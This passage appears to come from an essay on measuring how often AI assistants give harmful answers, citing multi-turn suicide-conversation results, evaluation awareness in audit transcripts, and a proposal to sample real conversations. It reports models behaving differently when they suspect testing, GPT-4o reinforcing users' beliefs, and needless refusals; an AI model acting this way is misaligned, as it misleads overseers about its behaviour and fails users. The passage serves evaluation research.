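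Single-question tests also miss what happens in longer conversations, where Bing failed. Anthropic reported that in conversations of several turns about suicide and self-harm, Claude Opus 4.5 responded appropriately in 86% of scenarios, Sonnet 4.5 in 78%, and the older Opus 4.1 in 56%. These scenarios are difficult by design, and an inappropriate response to someone in distress is not the same as abuse. Still, the 86% result is a reason not to treat 99.78% as a measure of how the same model behaves everywhere. Anthropic thought the improvement came partly from models acknowledging a user's beliefs with empathy without reinforcing them, a balance GPT-4o had lost.

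Models may also behave differently when they suspect they are being tested. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) points out that Anthropic found signs that this suspicion had shaped a choice in 43% of its audit transcripts for Claude Mythos 5.2, up from 36% for Opus 5.5. It adds that Anthropic gave little indication of how the suspicion had changed the model's behaviour.

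A company could better measure how often its assistant gives harmful answers by sampling ordinary conversations at random, with privacy protections, and having people and software check them for abuse, flattery, polite but demeaning remarks and needless refusals. It could then publish the rate of each per million answers before and after every change to the model, its instructions or its filters. Activision already tracks how much abusive voice chat Call of Duty players are exposed to in ordinary matches, although it publishes only the percentage change. The sample would have to be large to detect rare abuse. If one answer in 100,000 is abusive, a sample of 100,000 answers has about a 37% chance of containing no abuse.
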